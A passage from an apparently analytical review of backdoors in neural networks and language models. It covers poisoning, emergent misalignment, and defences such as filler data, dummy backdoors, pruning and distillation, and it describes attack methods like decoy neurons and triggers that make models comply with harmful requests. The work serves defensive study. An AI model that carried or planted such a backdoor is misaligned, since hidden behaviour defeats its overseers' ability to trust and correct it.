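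Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts to remove. Many features distinguished the trigger from other text almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the model from switching to French. Features in the running total that passes from layer to layer had more effect, and removing a selected group of them at a middle layer reduced the rate of French output by up to 79 percentage points. A part that is active only when the trigger appears may therefore contribute little to the behaviour.

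Changing language is a skill these models use all the time. Lasnier and colleagues say it is still unknown whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of the model or need their own.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers knew the trigger. A dormant behaviour learned by accident would be much harder to study, because nobody would know what to look for. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The broader behaviour is unintended in the sense that the examples don't contain it, although researchers now choose such data to produce it. It also appears on ordinary questions, so it is not dormant.

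This behaviour can require only a small change to the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses an existing experiment in which training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice is enough to produce it in Qwen2.5-14B. The paper questions how robust the effect is.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on a coding task. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the rank-1 adapter caused more misbehaviour on unrelated questions than the higher-rank adapters did. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate was about 2% or less at every rank. The paper concludes that the effect of low rank depends on model size. But a rank-1 adapter trained on the financial advice had produced misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model, so the kind of data must matter too. The comparison between sizes also used only one learning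 rate and one training run for each setting.

The rank-1 result doesn't show that misalignment needs less room than the coding task. The rank-64 adapters learned the task better, and the paper attributes the difference partly to how far training had progressed. At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned neither the task nor the misbehaviour.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a dormant behaviour could also arise by accident. Training does not depend on why someone wrote a document, so a few hundred web pages that happen to pair an unusual phrase with an unusual response might have the same effect as 250 poisoned ones. However, the poisoned documents all contained the same trigger followed by the same kind of text. Accidental patterns are rarely so consistent, so a model might need many more examples to learn them.

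## Filling spare capacity on purpose

If a hidden behaviour needs unused capacity, developers might keep it out by filling that capacity first. They could train a network on harmless material, such as random facts or meaningless labels, until nothing else fits. The filler would have to occupy the capacity that the hidden behaviour would otherwise use and remain through later training, without displacing much of what the network is supposed to know.

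### Random labels in federated learning

The closest test of this idea comes from federated learning, in which many parties, called clients, train one network without sharing their data. A server sends out the current network, some of the clients train it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A malicious client can try to plant a backdoor through its changes.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, argue that such attacks succeed because honest clients hardly change the network's redundant weights, so nothing cancels the attacker's changes to them. They cite an attack that avoids the weights that honest training changes most. When it avoided 10% of the weights, the trigger worked 66.4% of the time after 80 rounds, more than twice as often as with an attack that could change any weight.

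Their defence tries to put the redundant weights to use. At the start of each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes images unrelated to the task, adds random noise and gives each one a random label from the task's classes. These are the flood data.
2. It labels a second set of unrelated images with the network's own answers. These stand in for the clients' private data, which the server can't see.
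3. It finds the weights whose gradients change most when it adds the flood data to the stand-ins, and selects about 15% of the network in this way.
4. It trains only those weights on both sets of images, then sends the network to the clients.

The labels and noise change every round, so the network always has something new to learn.

Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One attacker took part in every round, for 600 rounds with fixed triggers and 100 rounds with triggers it kept optimizing. The server used 800 flood images. Both versions in the table also limited the size of each client's change.

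| Trigger | Backdoor success, no filling | Backdoor success, filling | Accuracy, no filling | Accuracy, filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern blended into the image | 79.5% | 10.0% | 91.0% | 87.9% |
| Striped wall behind a car | 64.4% | 14.9% | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| Optimized (CerP) | 79.1% | 30.8% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Optimized (PFedBA) | 97.5% | 36.0% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

Random guessing among ten classes would produce 10%. On CIFAR-100, filling spare capacity reduced a backdoor's success rate from 65.2% to 0.3%, while accuracy on the real task fell from 68.6% to 65.6%.

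These results show that the server can protect redundant weights, but it can't have done so by filling them. Labels for 800 images drawn at random from ten classes contain about 2,700 bits. ResNet18, the network in the table, has about 11 million weights. At only 0.4 bits per weight, the amount Song and colleagues' object classifier stored, it could hold 4.4 million bits, more than 1,600 times as much.

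The flood data seem to work by making honest training change more of the network's weights. In a separate experiment without clients, Dai and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary images and flood data, then measured its gradients on ordinary images. Many more weights had large gradients than after training on either kind of image alone. Honest clients would therefore change those weights too, which would dilute the attacker's changes when the server averages the clients' updates. The researchers did not test whether the method keeps backdoors out when a single developer trains the network.

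The protection also wears off. With 200 flood images, the backdoor reached a success rate of 35% by round 588. With 400 images this took until round 1,874, and with 800 until round 2,104. Accuracy fell from 89.0% with 200 images to 86.7% with 800, compared with 90.2% in a run without an attack. Spreading 400 images over 25% of the weights instead of 15% shortened the protection from 1,910 rounds to 1,369 but reduced accuracy less. Two runs with the same settings differed by 36 rounds, so small differences are weak evidence that a setting matters.

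The content of the filler mattered as much as its amount. One backdoor attack succeeded 79% of the time without filler. Filler made from varied photographs cut that rate to 23–29%, compared with 56–63% for pure noise and 65–72% for handwritten characters.

An attacker who knew about the defence and avoided the protected weights did only slightly better, reaching 19.7%. An attacker who sent large malicious changes was a bigger problem. Filling alone left the backdoor at 52.5%, and limiting the size of changes alone left it at 69.3%, but the two together reduced it to 18.9%.

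### Planting a harmless backdoor

Some defences plant a backdoor of their own. Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, train an image classifier to shift its answer by one class whenever a defensive trigger is present, so it labels a picture of class 3 as class 4. The user adds this trigger to every image and shifts the answer back. The trigger uses pixel values that no real image can contain, so attackers cannot copy it.

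The defensive backdoor is meant to override the malicious one without replacing it. Wei and colleagues note that an input carrying only the malicious trigger still sets off the malicious backdoor.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *P2P*. They added a harmless prompt to 20% to 30% of the training examples and gave those examples new labels. When they used LLaMA-3.1-8B to classify film reviews, the success rates of six attacks fell from at least 99.8% to between 4% and 11%, and accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly. When they used Qwen-3-8B to solve mathematical problems, the success rates of five attacks fell from above 90% to below 1%. These results don't show that the original backdoors are gone, because the user has to add the harmless prompt to every input and, for classification, the method accepts only the new labels as answers.

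*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about spare capacity. The researchers started with language models of seven and eight billion parameters that contained a backdoor of unknown form. Its trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They used a small adapter to plant a second, "dummy" backdoor with the same effect and a known trigger, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger was present. The table shows how often the unknown trigger worked at each stage in Llama-3.1-8B.

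| Unknown trigger | At first | After planting the dummy | After removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense string | 83.8% | 80.8% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% |
| A particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 79.8% | 2.0% |

Planting the dummy hardly affected the unknown backdoor. In another experiment, the same model learned three unknown backdoors and a dummy together, and each worked between 66% and 96% of the time. If capacity had been scarce, they should have interfered with each other more.

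One result does look like displacement. In Mistral-7B, where a different backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult, planting a dummy reduced the success of the sentence-structure trigger from 96% to 32%. The other two triggers still worked at least 87% of the time. The model's helpfulness score also fell from 4.66 to 3.69 out of 10, so the training may have damaged the model more generally.

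Removing the dummy probably worked because the two backdoors used some of the same internal mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues compared the average change each trigger caused in the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For different kinds of trigger, it was usually 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may be due to the backdoors producing similar outputs.

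The method requires knowing what the hidden behaviour does. A dummy that produced insults did not reliably remove a backdoor that produced compliance. A developer worried about an unknown behaviour would need many dummies and might still lack the right one.

### What filler costs

Allen-Zhu and Li also used invented biographies to measure how much junk text reduces the number of useful facts a model stores. Only an eighth of the training text described the people the model was later tested on. The rest was junk, which in most experiments described another 100 million invented people. The table compares the useful facts stored per parameter with the result when each fact appeared 100 times and there was no junk.

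| Junk | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people | 100 | As little as 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

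The junk took up little capacity because each of the 100 million people in it appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. It mainly slowed the learning of useful facts, which is why more repetition recovered most of the loss.

The repetitive junk was harmless because it contained so little information. At about 50 bits per person, the facts about 1,000 people come to only 50,000 bits, which the models could store with nearly all their capacity left. The varied junk harmed useful knowledge even though it didn't fill the models.

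Allen-Zhu and Li marked the useful text by putting a special token at the start of each passage, much as a web address might identify an article from Wikipedia. The model can then learn to treat biographies worth learning differently from ones that will never come up again, which otherwise look the same. They report that marking the junk instead also works.

Developers who add filler deliberately could easily mark it, which might prevent most of the slowdown. But filler only works if the model stores it, and stored filler takes up capacity even when it is marked. In a model that is already nearly full, each bit of filler would replace about one bit of something else.

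### Emptying the room instead

Developers could also delete the unused parts. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues removed the neurons least active on ordinary inputs. They had to remove 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer before the success rate of their simple backdoors fell sharply, but accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level.

They then designed an attack to defeat this defence. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. In the face-recognition network, accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working.

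This attack is also evidence against filling spare capacity as a defense. In the traffic-sign and speech networks, ordinary inputs and the backdoor together used 3% to 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. The attacker planted the backdoor while most of that layer's other neurons were missing, which limited the attacker more than filling those neurons would have. The other layers were intact, however, so the networks as a whole were far from full.

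The remedy in *Fine-Pruning* is to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean data. The table shows how often each backdoor worked.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, attack with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
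| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The combined defence lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign backdoors were the hardest to remove, partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Later work found that backdoors can share neurons with the ordinary task. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured how much deleting each filter of an image classifier harmed the ordinary task and the backdoor. Some filters mattered for only one, some for both and some for neither. Filters that served the backdoor tended to have larger weights than their importance for the ordinary task would suggest. This makes them easier to find, but magnitude pruning would tend to keep them. Some advanced attacks use smaller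 weights, so Li and colleagues needed extra steps to expose them.

Pruning has been less successful at removing backdoors from language models. Iwahana and colleagues set the smaller half of their adapters' weights to zero, and the three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B still worked 71% to 92% of the time. They chose the weights by size alone, so pruning weights specific to the backdoor might work better.

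### What further training leaves behind

Fine-tuning removes some backdoors but barely affects others. Liu and colleagues explain that a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training example receives no gradient, so its weights don't change. A backdoor stored in such neurons therefore survives fine-tuning on clean data. The attack with decoys is easier to remove by fine-tuning in the traffic-sign network because the neurons that store it also respond to ordinary inputs.

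*Fine-Pruning* tested three networks. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) covers more kinds of attack, comparing fine-tuning with distillation on CIFAR-10. In this form of distillation, a second model guides the retraining of the backdoored one.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Clean accuracy before and after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 92.3%, 92.6% |
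| WaNet | 97.6% | 18.4% | 10.9% | 90.0%, 93.3% |
| SIG | 89.0% | 83.9% | 6.8% | 92.9%, 81.8% |
| Blended | 92.9% | 92.4% | 3.8% | 93.1%, 80.8% |
| Trojan | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 93.0%, 93.1% |

Distillation removed two backdoors that fine-tuning did not, but accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points in both cases. It failed completely against the Trojan attack. A new network trained only on the old one's answers to clean inputs would be unlikely to acquire a dormant behaviour. The distillation method tested here starts from the backdoored weights, so training has to remove a behaviour the network already has.

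Even a backdoor that has stopped working may still be partly present. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues looked at defences that prune a network and then fine-tune it on clean data to restore its accuracy. They found that ordinary fine-tuning can bring the backdoor back. Part of the backdoor must have survived the pruning, because clean data contain no trigger from which the network could learn it again.

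Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models on refusals of harmful requests. Afterwards, the nonsense-string trigger still worked 57.6% of the time and the Shakespearean-style trigger 87.9%, though the success rate of the sentence-structure trigger fell to 24.2%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a planted behaviour became less reliable only slowly during further training on clean text.

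Filler stored in dormant weights would last if later training left those weights alone, but so would any backdoor already there. An attacker's training, however, includes the trigger, so it can change any weights the trigger activates. Unless the training data also include tests of the filler, the attacker can overwrite it without penalty.

In BackdoorIndicator, an earlier federated defence, the server plants a harmless task that reacts to malicious changes and so helps to identify them. Dai and colleagues found that attackers with a high learning rate gradually erased the planted task. In one such test, the malicious backdoor reached a success rate of 80%. TrojanDam avoids this problem by renewing its filler before every round, which only someone who controls the training throughout can do.

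### Noise in the last digits

Many of the binary digits in each weight are unnecessary, so developers could overwrite them with random ones. This would destroy a message hidden there, such as the phone number in the toy network, but such a message does nothing until somebody extracts it. Overwriting the digits probably wouldn't remove a hidden behaviour, because a behaviour works through the network's calculations, where small random changes to the weights mostly cancel out.

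As an illustration, a bfloat16 weight has seven mantissa digits. Randomizing the last three typically changes the weight by about 2%. If a neuron adds up 4,096 equal contributions, independent errors of 2% change the sum by only about

2% / √4,096 ≈ 0.03%

A backdoor that depends on such sums would hardly notice the noise, and neither would anything else the network does.

Rounding the weights is a harsher test, because it discards digits that might matter. When Iwahana and colleagues rounded Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, the success rate fell from 83.8% to 82.8% for the nonsense string, from 92.9% to 87.9% for the Shakespearean style, and from 77.8% to 68.7% for the sentence structure.

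Larger amounts of noise must work eventually because, as Liu and colleagues point out, enough noise would amount to starting again from random weights. They suggest adding some before fine-tuning but leave open how much would be needed. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, a federated defence called FLAME, which filters and limits the clients' changes and then adds noise, did worse against most attacks than limiting the changes alone. One blended trigger worked 89.0% of the time with FLAME and 78.7% without it. Because FLAME combines several steps, these results don't show the effect of noise alone.

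Noise also fails as filler. The random digits do not resist later changes, so the next round of training can write over them.

### A budget for filling

A rough, illustrative calculation shows how full a model would have to be to leave no room for a hidden behaviour. Suppose the behaviour needs a rank-one change to a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The change has 8,192 parameters, so at 16 bits each it takes up about 131,000 bits. A model with eight billion parameters can store 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, or 28.8 billion at 3.6, so the change would need about 0.0008% or 0.0005% of the model's capacity. The table uses the lower estimate of capacity.

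| Share of capacity filled | Bits left | Rank-one changes that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 billion | 12,000 |
| 99% | 160 million | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 16 million | 120 |
| 99.99% | 1.6 million | 12 |
| 99.999% | 160,000 | 1 |

By this estimate, the spare capacity would have to be filled almost completely. The true requirement could be even stricter, because the estimate assumes that each parameter of the change holds 16 bits, the most it can. At 3.6 bits each, the change would take up only 29,000 bits. A more complicated behaviour would need more, but even one a hundred times as large would fit into a model that was 99.9% full.

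No developer could reliably fill a model to 99.999% of its capacity, because estimates of total capacity differ by a factor of almost two. Nobody could tell a model that was 99.999% full from one that was 90% full.

Filling the model would also take a lot of training. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold the biographies of about 320 million invented people. Each biography is 70 tokens long and would have to appear 1,000 times to be stored at that rate, so the filler would total about 22 trillion tokens, roughly 1.5 times the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training text. Random strings would need fewer tokens, because they can carry 11 bits per token and a biography carries less than one. Enough random strings to fill the model at 3.6 bits per parameter would total 2.6 billion tokens, though the model would need many passes through them.

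A full network can still learn something new by losing something old, and adding a feature usually increases interference slightly instead of hitting a hard limit. Even a completely full model could therefore acquire the behaviour by losing 131,000 bits of filler. The calculation leaves this out because it treats capacity as a fixed amount of interchangeable space.

In principle, developers could detect the change by checking for missing filler, but they might have to test many biographies. 131,000 bits correspond to about 2,600 of the 320 million biographies. If the change erased only those, a random test would have to cover about 120,000 biographies to find one that was missing. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably erase some as well, so the check would also produce false alarms.

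### Filling only the right places

A defender of the proposal could reply that filler only needs to occupy the parts of the network that a hidden behaviour would use. The linear classifier from Manoj and Blum's theory shows how this could work. Its score was x₁ + c · x₃, and the attacker could choose c freely because x₃ was zero in all real data. Adding more examples with x₃ at zero would not have restricted c. But suppose the developer adds two training examples in which x₃ is 1, with x₁ at 0.1 labelled "yes" and x₁ at −0.1 labelled "no". To get both right, c has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the trigger can change an answer only when x₁ is within 0.1 of zero.

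The developer has to know that x₃ is the number to worry about. A language model has far more possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ triggers of nine tokens, and no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. The reply therefore depends on whether protection against some triggers extends to others.

There is some evidence that filling spare capacity on purpose can weaken attackers' triggers. TrojanDam's random photographs contained none of these triggers but still made them much less effective. It protected only about 15% of the weights, and attackers who avoided those weights gained little. This suggests that which weights are filled matters more than how many, at least while honest clients keep changing the rest. The kind of unusual input also matters, since handwritten characters and noise worked poorly.

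The language-model experiments suggest that different triggers may act through the same later steps in the model's computation. Removing a dummy backdoor triggered by a single made-up word also disabled backdoors triggered by style or sentence structure, provided they had the same effect. If many triggers share these steps, a developer would have far fewer places to protect than there are triggers. But the model may also use the same steps to determine whether to refuse an ordinary request. Filler can't occupy steps that the model needs, so the developer would have to train them to produce the correct response instead, as Iwahana and colleagues did.
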